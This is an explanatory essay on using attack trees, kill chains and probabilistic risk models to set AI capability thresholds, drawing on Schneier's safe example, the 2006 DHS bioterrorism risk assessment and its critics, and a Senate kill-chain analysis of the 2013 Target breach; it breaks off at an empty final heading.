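# Attack trees and kill chains as a basis for AI capability thresholds

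## Attack trees, kill chains and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has committed to strengthen a model's safeguards or halt work on it. Developers of the most capable models publish these thresholds in their policies, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. To set a threshold, many of them use a method from security engineering. They break an attack into steps, identify the steps that now stop most attackers, and treat a model as dangerous once it can get people past them.

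Security analysts have two well-known ways of describing an attack. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. A kill chain lists the stages of an attack in order. Defenders devised both to analyze attacks on particular systems, such as a safe or a company's network, years before anyone had to decide whether to release a powerful AI model. Researchers and security practitioners disagree about how far to rely on them for that decision.

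### Attack trees

In *Attack Trees* (1999), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained the method using a safe as an example. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is at the top of the tree, and four ways to achieve it are below: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or get the installer to fit it badly. Some of these divide further. An attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from someone who knows it, and the second route divides into bribery, blackmail, threats and eavesdropping.

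Each point in the tree is a node, and the nodes directly below it are its children. The attacker needs only one of the children at an OR node but all of them at an AND node. Every branching point in the safe example is an OR node except eavesdropping, where the attacker has to listen in on a conversation and also get someone to say the combination during it.

Schneier then put a price on each action. He points out that the prices are invented, but they show how the calculation works. His patent from the previous year, Schneier (1998), *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, has the same tree with the costs written out. The only difference is that the patent has the bribe at $60,000 and the threats at $20,000, while the article reverses them. The costs below use the article's figures for those two actions.

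| Attacker's action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Cut the safe open | $10,000 |
| Bribe someone who knows the combination | $20,000 |
| Pick the lock | $30,000 |
| Threaten someone who knows the combination | $60,000 |
| Find the combination written down | $75,000 |
| Blackmail someone who knows the combination | $100,000 |
| Get the installer to fit the safe badly | $100,000 |
| Eavesdrop, part one: listen to the conversation | $20,000 |
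| Eavesdrop, part two: get someone to state the combination | $40,000 |

To find the cheapest attack, the analyst works up from the bottom of the tree. An AND node costs the sum of its children, since the attacker has to pay for them all. An OR node costs the same as its cheapest child, since a sensible attacker would choose that one. Eavesdropping therefore costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. Getting the combination from someone who knows it costs $20,000, the price of a bribe, which is cheaper than blackmail, threats or eavesdropping. Finding the combination written down costs $75,000, so the bribe is also the cheapest way to learn it. Picking the lock costs $30,000, cutting the safe open $10,000 and the bad installation $100,000, so the cheapest attack overall is cutting.

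That answer holds only for an attacker with the equipment to cut open the safe. Lock-picking also needs special equipment, so an attacker without any would use the $20,000 bribe. Suppose the owner pays the employee more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000. Schneier calculates that the attack would then cost $60,000, because the attacker would switch to threats. Raising the cost of the bribe by $60,000 therefore raises the cost of the attack by only $40,000.

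The same reasoning applies in reverse to any tool that helps the attacker. If a new tool halved the cost of picking the lock, to $15,000, nothing would change for an attacker who can already cut the safe open for $10,000. Under an AND node, however, a saving on any step lowers the total cost by the same amount. If an analyst marks nodes simply as possible or impossible, as in the first version Schneier presents, one impossible child makes an AND node impossible, no matter how easy the others become. Arguments about AI thresholds rely heavily on this last property.

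Analysts can also assign probabilities to the nodes. *Attack Trees*, a lecture by Gadyatskaya (2018) at the University of Luxembourg, sets out the usual rules. At an AND node, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. The patent gives a 60% chance of listening to the conversation and a 20% chance of getting someone to state the combination, so eavesdropping has a 12% chance of success. At an OR node, the analyst calculates the chance that every branch fails and subtracts it from one. With a bribe at 25% and blackmail at 15%, that gives 1 − (0.75 × 0.85), or about 36%. This assumes that the attacker tries both and that success at one does not affect the chance of success at the other. Schneier also draws separate trees for the chance that an attack succeeds and the chance that an attacker chooses it, and anyone estimating harm needs both probabilities.

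### The kill chain and ATT&CK

The phrase "kill chain" comes from US military targeting doctrine, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. At the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted the idea to computer intrusions. They had in mind well-resourced groups that pursue the same organisations for years. Their chain has seven stages:

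1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packages malicious code in a form ready to send.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target's network.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually by way of a software flaw.
5. Installation: the intruder gains a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel back to the intruder.
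7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, typically copying data out.

Hutchins and colleagues argued that because the intruder must get through every stage, "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". They added that intruders reuse tools and infrastructure because building everything afresh for each attempt is too expensive. A defender who has studied one attempt will therefore recognise parts of the next. They concluded, contrary to the conventional wisdom of the time, that such intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders.

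They illustrated this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and, when they analysed it, found a previously unknown software flaw. In March the group used the same flaw again with new packaging and delivery infrastructure. This got past the defences at those stages, but a defence elsewhere in the chain was still in place. By June the defenders had protection at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

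In attack-tree terms, a kill chain is a single AND node whose children come in a fixed order, which Gadyatskaya's lecture calls a sequential AND, or SAND. The chain leaves out the OR nodes inside each stage. For example, Hutchins and colleagues list three common delivery routes that Lockheed Martin's analysts saw between 2004 and 2010. Blocking one route stops an attempt that relies on it, as in December, but a defender has to block every route to close the stage for good. The claim about a single mitigation is therefore safest when it concerns one particular attempt. Practitioners have since raised wider objections to the model, including to its fixed order.

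MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, takes a different approach in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of what intruders do. It began the catalogue in 2013 with attacks on Windows business networks. The entries have two main levels. A tactic is an intruder's aim at some point in the operation, such as getting hold of passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no order and may not all occur in one intrusion, because intruders' goals change as they go. MITRE regards ATT&CK and the kill chain as complementary, with ATT&CK the more detailed of the two.

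MITRE revises the catalogue repeatedly. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Six months earlier, MITRE had split the defense evasion tactic into stealth and defense impairment. Most entries come from public reports of real incidents, and some come from published research on new techniques. This helps defenders because they know the behaviour is real, but a method usually enters the catalogue after someone has used it. The October version added several AI-enabled techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

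ATT&CK gives analysts a shared vocabulary and a way to check whether a test of an AI model has skipped an entire kind of behaviour. It does not show which behaviours an attack requires, so anyone arguing that a model has removed an obstacle must first decide which entries belong under an AND node and which are alternatives.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing such a policy, and four more joined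 later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

Nine of the twelve policies, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, contained capability thresholds. With each threshold, the developer promises to have certain protections in place if tests show that a model has reached a given level. These might be stronger security against theft of the model or tighter limits on what users can get from it. If the protections are not ready, most of the policies call for halting deployment, and eight of the twelve also set conditions for halting development.

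Governments have begun to build on the practice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company's poorly placed threshold can therefore become a legal matter as well as an internal one.

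*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, from risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be before the activity becomes unacceptable. (In 2023, however, OpenAI called its own capability thresholds "risk thresholds".) Aviation regulators, for example, set limits on risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. Many regulators in different industries accept the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree much less about disasters, and the likelihood they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year down to one in a hundred billion.

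Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, mainly because they concern the harm itself. That harm depends on the model's abilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Risk thresholds also put different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so a company can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to one standard. With capability thresholds alone, it might be strict about one and lax about the other without noticing. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk estimate is acceptable after seeing it.

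Risk estimates rest largely on modelling and expert judgment because there have been few incidents to learn from. The relevant information is also divided. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. A company that may proceed only if its estimate is low also has an incentive to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of their proposal. Tests of a model's abilities are imperfect, but their results are much less uncertain.

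They therefore recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then map the routes from a model's abilities to harm, and then set its capability thresholds where the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. They suggest mapping these routes with risk models, of which attack trees are one existing form. Until risk estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They also note that in 2024 most companies asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm but gave little attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

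Industry reached a similar view for more practical reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up, compared several kinds of threshold, including limits on the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger, so it works best as a first filter. The Forum's *Issue Brief* describes capability thresholds as "an effective compromise" between computing power and risk, and reports that developers use them more than any other kind. It also warns that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people will use a system after release.

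### From a list of steps to a threshold

If a capability threshold is a stand-in for risk, attack trees and kill chains connect the two. An analyst divides the attack into the steps an attacker must complete and finds the bottleneck, the step so hard or expensive that it stops most attackers. The threshold is then set at the point where a model would get them past that step. Google DeepMind's policy comes close to stating this outright. As METR quotes it, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines its levels as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause that harm.

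The argument works only if the set of paths is complete, the bottlenecks are in the right places, and the rule for combining the results for single steps into one judgment is sound.

Schneier never thought an attack tree could be complete. He described his tree of attacks on a safe as incomplete and advised analysts to pass their trees to other people, over several months if necessary, to catch what they had missed. In the patent, he also added nodes labelled "unknown attack", which appear only under OR nodes because an attack nobody has thought of is one more alternative. The analyst assigns them a low cost after a brief search and a high cost after a long one. This makes the tree's incompleteness explicit, but the assigned cost in effect measures how thoroughly the analyst searched.

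Omitting a path from the diagram can lead to a threshold that comes too late or too early. If AI makes the missing path easy, the threshold will come too late, because nobody is testing for the abilities that matter. If the missing path was already easy without AI, attackers could avoid the bottleneck shown in the diagram anyway, so an AI model that removes it adds less danger than the diagram suggests. Koessler and colleagues think a comprehensive model of AI risks is extremely difficult to build, and suggest that companies start with a few key scenarios.

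Schneier found that people often look for a system's weaknesses, and so for its strengths, in the wrong place. His example was PGP, an email encryption program whose users argued about how long the encryption key should be. His attack tree showed that key length hardly mattered, because an attacker had many easier ways to read a message than breaking the encryption. An AI model that became very good at breaking such keys would be a remarkable piece of technology, but it would change little for most attackers on that tree.

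The bottleneck also depends on the attacker. Schneier insisted that an attack tree is useful only with knowledge of the attackers, who differ in skill, money, access and tolerance for risk. A step that stops a beginner may be routine for an expert, so a claim that AI has removed the bottleneck is incomplete unless it specifies for which attackers. The values in a tree also change as attacks get easier, so a tree that was right when a company set its threshold may be wrong two years later.

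Aggregation looks like a technicality, but a single line of arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Take an attack with ten required steps, independent of one another, each of which succeeds nine times in ten:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The attack as a whole succeeds about one time in three. Someone who looked at each step separately might think the attack was almost certain to succeed, because each of the ten steps is very likely to succeed. If one step is a bottleneck that succeeds only one time in ten, the chance for the whole attack falls to about 4%. Making one of the easy steps certain would barely change that figure, whereas raising the hard step's chance to 50% would bring it to about 19%. On these assumptions, this is a good reason to concentrate on bottlenecks.

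These assumptions may not hold, though. If a model gives modest help everywhere, raising the chance of success at each of the ten steps from 90% to 95%, the chance for the whole attack rises from 35% to 60%, even though no step was a bottleneck and no single test would have shown a dramatic change. If the attacker instead gets two tries at each step, with a 90% chance each time, every step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack about 90%. Retrying is a realistic assumption, since the groups Hutchins and colleagues studied made repeated attempts. The steps may also not be independent. If the same competence carries a team through all ten, teams that manage one will tend to manage the rest, and the true chance of success for the whole attack could be anywhere up to 90%.

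The result also depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. If each step has a 90% chance of success, an attack modelled as Lockheed Martin's seven stages has a 48% chance of succeeding. Much the same intrusion would have a 21% chance if the analyst treated each of MITRE's fifteen tactics as a required step, which MITRE does not do. Gadyatskaya gives an example with costs. An attack that needs "a hammer or a key, and also a hammer" is logically the same as one that needs a hammer. But if a hammer costs $10 and a key $20, the usual cost rules give $20 for the first description and $10 for the second, because they count the hammer twice in the first. An AI model that helps with several steps raises the same problem, since the attacker has to obtain it only once.

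Alternative routes to the same catastrophe need their own rule, and US rocket launches offer a precedent. Koessler and colleagues recount that launches used to face three separate risk limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three, later replaced them. A company that tests several such routes and clears each one separately has not assessed their combined risk.

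Breaking an attack into steps can also guard against wishful estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving the stages of a biological attack to separate assessors, so that none of them can steer the overall estimate. Someone still has to combine their estimates, and each assessor needs a basis for theirs. Gadyatskaya told her students that quantitative analysis is only as good as its data, and that data are not available for the actions at the bottom of an attack tree. She suggested starting higher up the tree with statistics on real incidents, as one can with fraud at cash machines. No such statistics exist for catastrophic attacks carried out with the help of AI.

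## The 2006 US bioterrorism risk assessment and its critics

The US government faced the same shortage of data when it assessed the risk of bioterrorism, and it relied on expert judgment. In April 2004, a directive from President George W. Bush required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat of biological weapons regularly, so that officials could decide which research and countermeasures to fund. The research contractor Battelle completed the first assessment in nine months (Okutani, 2007, *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*), and DHS sent the classified document to the White House in January 2006. Battelle's analysts had divided a bioterrorist attack into 17 steps, asked experts to estimate the probabilities, and ranked 28 biological agents by risk.

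DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, to review the method. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), advised officials not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS accepted many of the report's suggestions but disputed the main reasons for that advice. Because the assessment was classified, most of what outsiders know about it comes from this dispute.

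### How the event tree worked

An event tree follows an initiating event through successive branch points, with a probability for each outcome. It runs forward in time, whereas an attack tree works back from the goal. A complete path through the event tree is called a scenario. To find a scenario's probability, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the path, each of which may depend on what happened earlier. The risk from an agent is then a sum over all the scenarios that involve it:

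risk = sum of (probability of scenario × expected deaths in that scenario)

Engineers developed this approach, known as probabilistic risk assessment, for nuclear reactors, where serious accidents are too rare for ordinary statistics. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, Battelle's Richard Denning told the committee that applying it to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward", but the committee came to disagree.

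The attackers make a choice at 12 of the 17 stages, and the defenders may detect or stop them at the other five. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the final report, gives a theoretical maximum of about 350 million paths for each agent, calculated from as few as 5,448 separate probabilities. Many paths ended early because the attempt failed or the defenders intervened, so one agent had only 1,184 scenarios and the agent with the largest tree had 192,928.

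For each outcome, the experts gave an expected probability and indicated how far off it might be. Battelle's software drew values at random from the resulting ranges, 500 times for each agent, and calculated the risk each time. DHS reported the average for each agent along with a low and a high estimate (the 5th and 95th percentiles). It also normalized the figures, dividing them all by the total risk so that the averages for the 28 agents added up to 1. A reader could see, for example, that one agent carried twice the risk of another, but not how large either risk was.

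### Attackers who choose

The National Research Council objected mainly that DHS had modelled terrorists' decisions as random events. A terrorist group can look at the defences and attack somewhere else, whereas a reactor pump fails at much the same rate whatever the operators have done to the rest of the plant. The council therefore wanted the probability of each terrorist decision to be "an output of analysis, not an input".

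It gave the example of scientists discovering that one of the agents was far more harmful than anyone had thought. DHS would raise its estimate of the deaths, but every probability in the tree would stay the same, so the terrorists in the model would be no more likely to choose that agent.

The same problem arises when defences change. Suppose an attack has two possible routes, with expected losses of 1,000 and 800, and experts think attackers will take the first 60% of the time. The risk is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 800 = 920. A new defence then halves the losses on the first route. If the analyst keeps the old probabilities, the risk falls to 620, and the defence seems to have cut it by about a third. But if attackers notice the defence and all take the second route, the risk is 800, a cut of only 13%. Schneier's attacker switched methods in the same way when the bribe became more expensive.

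In a technical review of the council's draft, DHS (2008) replied that its experts had already allowed for attackers' intelligence. The intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed terrorists' objectives and decision-making, and had considered how much harm an attack might do. At a meeting in February 2007, Stephen Pollock, a member of the council's committee, said it was entirely possible that the analysts had accounted for all this in their probabilities. DHS complained that his view did not appear in the final report.

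The committee had seen no evidence that anyone had analysed the attackers' decisions in the necessary depth. It also understood from the documents that most of the experts worked for Battelle, which is hard to reconcile with DHS's description of them as intelligence analysts. Outsiders cannot settle this without the classified report. Even if DHS is right, the analysts' numbers describe attackers who face one set of defences, so the numbers go out of date when those defences change.

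DHS commissioned two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to answer this objection. They argued that every probability depends on what people know at the time, so an analyst can estimate the probabilities given today's defences and estimate them again when something changes. This argument is reasonable for a ranking meant to describe the present. It is less convincing for guiding investment, the purpose set out in the president's directive, because comparing ten possible defences would require ten new sets of estimates. The council also found the software slow and so awkward that its creators had to look after it.

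Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven specialists. Five agreed that event trees are useful for analysing terrorism risk. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using them alone and wanted to add other methods. The poll is good evidence that specialists disagreed with any blanket rejection of event trees. But the seven did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so the questions were about event trees in general, and the answers provide little evidence about the assessment itself. The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests, since one of the council's recommendations was to explore other models "in addition to using event trees".

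### Attackers who know too much

The council proposed three alternatives. In the first, the analyst works out which choices would best serve the terrorists' goals and assumes they make them. In the second, the defender invests first, the attacker responds after seeing the investment, and the defender then responds to the attack. The third uses game theory and treats the consequences of each choice as partly random.

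DHS objected that these models, and the first two in particular, assume an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most harm. It considered this unrealistic for biological attacks, which involve many steps whose effects are hard to foresee. The US government still could not always predict the consequences after a decade of modeling them. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists *believe* the consequences will be, and DHS said that no such data existed. The council described its approach as a conservative estimate of risk, meaning one that errs on the high side, and did not claim to predict what terrorists would do.

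Overestimating a threat also has drawbacks. Okutani describes how US planners in the Second World War judged the biological threat by what was technically feasible and how much harm it could do, without estimating how likely the enemy was to use such weapons. They wrongly assumed that Germany had a biological weapons programme and built an American one much larger than anything Germany or Japan had. A model in which attackers always find the most harmful option could lead to the same mistake.

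Later researchers have looked for a compromise. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes adversarial risk analysis, a method first proposed in 2009. The analyst assumes that attackers pursue their own goals but is uncertain about those goals and about what the attackers believe. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) likewise makes the probability of an attack depend on what the defender does.

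In the example with two routes, suppose there is a 70% chance that attackers who would have used the first route notice the new defence and switch. The share using the first route then falls from 60% to 18%, and the risk is 0.18 × 500 + 0.82 × 800 = 746. This lies between the 620 that comes from ignoring the attackers' response and the 800 that comes from assuming they all notice the defence and switch. The choice of route is now an output, as the council wanted. But the 70% is still somebody's judgment, so the method still needs expert opinion, now on how likely attackers are to notice the defence and switch.

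### Multiplying small probabilities

Five members of the committee restated their case for a wider audience in a journal commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that if someone had used the DHS method to assess the threat of the September 11 attacks beforehand, experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and another to its choosing planes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, and officials would have dismissed the risk.

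The numbers in the DHS tree were certainly small. For a given agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more. With 50,000 deaths, such a scenario contributes

10⁻¹⁰ × 50,000 = 0.000005 expected deaths.

Dividing an attack tree more finely makes each path less likely but adds more paths, so the total probability stays the same. A low probability for each path is therefore not a mistake in itself. Almost any event looks improbable in advance if it is described in enough detail. The September 11 analogy considers a single path, while DHS added up all of them.

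The analogy is stronger when applied to which paths attackers take. Suppose an attack involves three choices with ten options each, and only one of the thousand combinations would be catastrophic, with a loss of 10,000. If attackers chose at random, that combination would add 10 to the expected loss. If they knew which one it was and chose it, it would add 10,000. Experts who are unsure what attackers will do may spread their probabilities over many options, and the more evenly they do so, the closer they come to assuming that attackers choose at random. Multiplying small probabilities is therefore dangerous largely because it can treat deliberate choices as random.

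Because DHS reported only relative risks, its published figures could not make bioterrorism as a whole look negligible, but the ranking could still be wrong if the method understated some agents more than others. The council objected that if the United States cut the expected harm from every agent to a third of its former level, DHS's normalized results would not change. DHS answered that it had explained the calculation to the committee, that its White House customer had asked for relative rankings, and that anyone could undo the normalization at the "push of a button". Readers could do that only if they had the total, as DHS did.

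### More detail than the data could support

The council also thought that much of the model's detail had no data behind it. DHS estimated how infectious diseases would spread with a standard type of epidemic model that follows people as they become exposed, fall ill and recover, but the council said the existing data could not support that level of detail for any pathogen on the list. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the result was an illusion of precision. The committee had already cautioned against "false precision that might be mistaken for accuracy" in the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007).

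DHS responded that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. The 2006 assessment used this type of epidemic model only for the six of its 28 agents that spread from person to person. The committee had relied on a presentation about plans for 2008. DHS also showed that some of the council's text closely followed an email from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a guest who had arrived late to that presentation and had spent about an hour on the subject. DHS said it had taken its disease data from more than 2,800 articles. If this account is right, the objection applies mainly to the planned 2008 assessment and only partly to the 2006 one.

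DHS and the council also disagreed about whether to ask experts for ranges of probabilities. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of some outcome is either 10% or 30%, with equal likelihood. The council pointed out that the overall results would be the same if the expert said 20%. It recommended asking for single probabilities, which would make the calculation faster and easier to explain. DHS replied that the ranges showed officials how uncertain the results were. Without them, officials might have accepted a strict ranking from 1 to 28 as sound. The council was right about the arithmetic, but DHS had a good reason to keep the ranges, provided its experts had a realistic sense of their own uncertainty.

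Then there were the alleged errors in the mathematics. DHS could identify only three in the draft and conceded one, in the formula for how many attacks a group would carry out before the defenders stopped it. If each further attack has a 90% chance of getting past the defenders, the expected number is

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

The formula in the assessment gave 1.25, and a correction from Battelle gave 91. DHS said the mistake made no difference because it affected the overall level of risk and cancelled out when each agent's risk was divided by the total. Even without normalization, DHS put the effect at a factor of two. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it also supports the council's complaint about normalization, because the published results would not show an error in the overall level of risk.

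The best evidence for the ranking was a second, simpler analysis that DHS carried out at the same time, which scored the agents against several criteria. According to DHS, it confirmed 75 to 80% of the priorities from the event tree. The council gave it only three sentences. The agreement supports the ranking, though less strongly if both methods relied on the same experts and data. It is also an argument for the council's advice to simplify, since the event tree may have added little to the simpler analysis.

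### Why the final verdict was harsher

The interim report had been much milder. The committee wrote there that DHS's use of the method appeared mostly consistent with accepted practice in fields such as nuclear and chemical safety. It encouraged DHS to build on the work and recommended that it state the purpose of the assessment clearly, improve the analysis of intelligent adversaries, and pay more attention to managing risk. It also suggested supplementing the experts' probabilities with attack trees and "red teams", groups of specialists who play the attacker.

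The committee explained the change by saying that it had based the interim report on two days of briefings in August 2006 and had received the full assessment only afterwards. It then learned of mathematical errors and other weaknesses from the full document and later meetings. It had also heard of no progress on its earlier recommendations by the time it finished its deliberations in May 2007.

DHS found this hard to accept. According to its records, it had sent the assessment to the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, to another member, Gerald Brown, and to the National Academies' headquarters on 16 October 2006. Both men had also had time to read it during a visit to Battelle on 3 October. DHS said the interim report was published in early 2007, at least three months after the delivery. The council says it issued the report electronically in November 2006, which would make the gap only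 weeks. On either account, two leading members had the assessment before the interim report came out, even if the rest of the committee did not.

The committee had also raised several of the faults earlier. The interim report included the objection about intelligent adversaries, and a footnote warned that normalization hides the size of the risk. Committee members had questioned the faulty formula during the October visit, and the interim report described the briefings as detailed enough to present the method adequately. DHS therefore had good grounds to ask why faults that had justified improving the assessment in 2006 justified setting it aside in 2008. But that complaint concerns how the committee reached its verdict and does not show that the objections were wrong. The interim report had also warned that the committee's conclusions might change in the final report.

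### What DHS changed

For its 2008 assessment, DHS corrected the formula and added indirect economic costs and effects on agriculture and the environment. With help from Pollock, it also revised how it calculated relative risk, but the results still did not show the size of the risk. It planned to start studying models of terrorists' decisions in the 2009 financial year. In October 2008, DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates. Parnell and colleagues wrote that nothing in the 2008 version would alter the committee's findings.

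Later reviewers mostly looked at whether anyone used the results. In *National Preparedness* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended closer coordination between DHS and the health department. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reported that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments since 2004. Of the 12 government response plans GAO examined, the assessments had directly informed two and indirectly informed seven. In the two direct cases, planners thought the assessments were more accurate than DHS's earlier assumptions. This is some evidence that officials found the assessments useful, but not that the probabilities were accurate.

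### Which objections apply to other models of attack

Some of the criticisms apply only to this assessment, because another team could use an event tree without the faulty formula, the slow software or the disputed epidemic model.

The objection about intelligent adversaries applies much more widely, but in a stepwise model it affects only the numbers that depend on attackers' choices, such as which target to attack or which route to take. The chance that a particular group will succeed at a step it has decided to attempt depends mostly on skill and resources, so an analyst can reasonably treat it as an input. AI developers' capability thresholds mainly concern this chance of success. However, an AI model that makes one route easier may draw attackers to it, so estimates of how often attackers use each route may no longer hold after its release. A kill chain has the same problem, because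 it leaves out attackers' choices only by having the analyst fix them in advance.

Errors also accumulate in long chains of expert estimates. If experts put each of 17 probabilities at half its true value, the product will be too low by a factor of 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. With seven stages, the factor is 128. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but experts who share assumptions may well err in the same direction. The council's advice to merge stages would reduce the problem, as long as experts can judge a larger step as accurately as its parts. The same caution applies to newer work that uses expert estimates for AI-assisted attacks, such as the risk models of the non-profit SaferAI.

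DHS chose to normalize its results. Other analysts can avoid doing so, and would have to if their work were used to set a threshold. If a new technology tripled the risk from all 28 agents, DHS's chart would look the same. Officials could use such a chart to decide which agents to study first, but not to determine when the risk from any of them had become unacceptable.

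## The Target breach and practitioners' objections to kill chains

DHS divided bioterrorism into steps to estimate the risk from attacks that had not happened, but a kill chain can also be used to explain a past attack. In late 2013, thieves broke into the network of Target, one of the largest retailers in the United States, and stole data on as many as 110 million customers. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by staff of the US Senate's commerce committee, goes through Lockheed Martin's seven stages in order and suggests what Target or its contractor could have done at each to stop the thieves.

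The exercise turned a confused set of press stories into a list of possible defences. It also ran into difficulties that security practitioners were starting to complain about. Some of these complaints matter mostly to companies defending a network, but others matter more to an AI developer that wants to call a model safe because the model cannot get an attacker through one of the stages.

### What the Senate staff found

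The thieves began with Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. At least two months before the theft, they sent Fazio infected emails and stole its login details. They entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, tested their malicious software on a few payment terminals, and had it on most of Target's terminals by 30 November. On 2 December they began sending the stolen data out. Target's managers told Congress that they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December.

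The staff identified four main opportunities that Target seemed to have missed:

1. Target gave network access to a contractor with weak security.
2. Its security team did not respond to automated warnings that someone was installing malicious software.
3. It had not properly isolated its most sensitive systems, so the thieves could reach customer data from less sensitive parts of the network.
4. Its security team did not respond to warnings about the routes by which the thieves planned to send the data out.

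They also had a suggestion for every stage. Under reconnaissance, they thought Target could have published less about its suppliers. Under weaponization, they noted that Fazio used a free antivirus program, meant for individuals, that did not check files in real time. For the last stage, they suggested letting the network upload data only to approved servers, which would have excluded the one in Russia that the thieves used. Target had already passed one checklist in September 2013, when an outside assessor certified that it met the payment card industry's security standards.

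The attack did not fit the seven stages neatly. The staff applied the first three stages mainly to the emails to Fazio, and the fourth to the payment terminals in Target's shops. They discussed the thieves' foothold inside Target only under the fifth stage, although the thieves must have had one before they could put anything on the terminals. They also put the thieves' movement from the billing system towards the payment system under the fifth stage, whereas Hutchins and colleagues had put this kind of movement under the seventh. Nobody had publicly explained how the thieves made this move. It may have been the hardest part of the attack, but the kill chain has no separate stage for it.

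### What hindsight adds

The staff worked from press reports and published analyses, and warned that the complete story might not emerge until Target finished its own investigation. They hedged most of their findings with the phrase "appears to have failed". A month later, Weiss and Miller (2014) summarised the findings for Congress in *The Target Data Breach* without this hedge, writing that the committee had concluded that Target missed opportunities.

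The ignored warnings look worst in retrospect, because a reader who already knows which alarm was real can easily forget the others. One warning had the generic label "malware.binary", and the staff accepted that Target's team might have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised alarms often. If it raised a thousand a week, for example, and each took half an hour to check, checking them all would occupy a dozen people full time.

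Still, much of the criticism does not depend on hindsight. Security products from two different companies had flagged the same server within days, which should have stood out even among many alarms. Visa had reportedly warned retailers about this type of malware in April and August 2013. Separating a contractor's billing portal from the payment system was also ordinary good practice.

Hindsight is more misleading about which steps the thieves *needed*. A successful attack got past every obstacle in its way, so an analyst can always describe it afterwards as a chain in which the defenders failed at each link. If Fazio's employees had ignored the emails, the thieves might have given up, or they might have emailed another of Target's suppliers. The record of one successful attack doesn't show which, because it contains only the route that worked.

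It is also hard to tell afterwards how difficult a step was. The thieves used a tailored version of a program that criminals sold for $1,800 to $2,300. A director at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a DHS official described it to Congress as "incredibly sophisticated". Experts disagreed this much about the software in a known attack, so their estimates of the skill a future attack will require deserve some caution.

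### Malware, the perimeter and insiders

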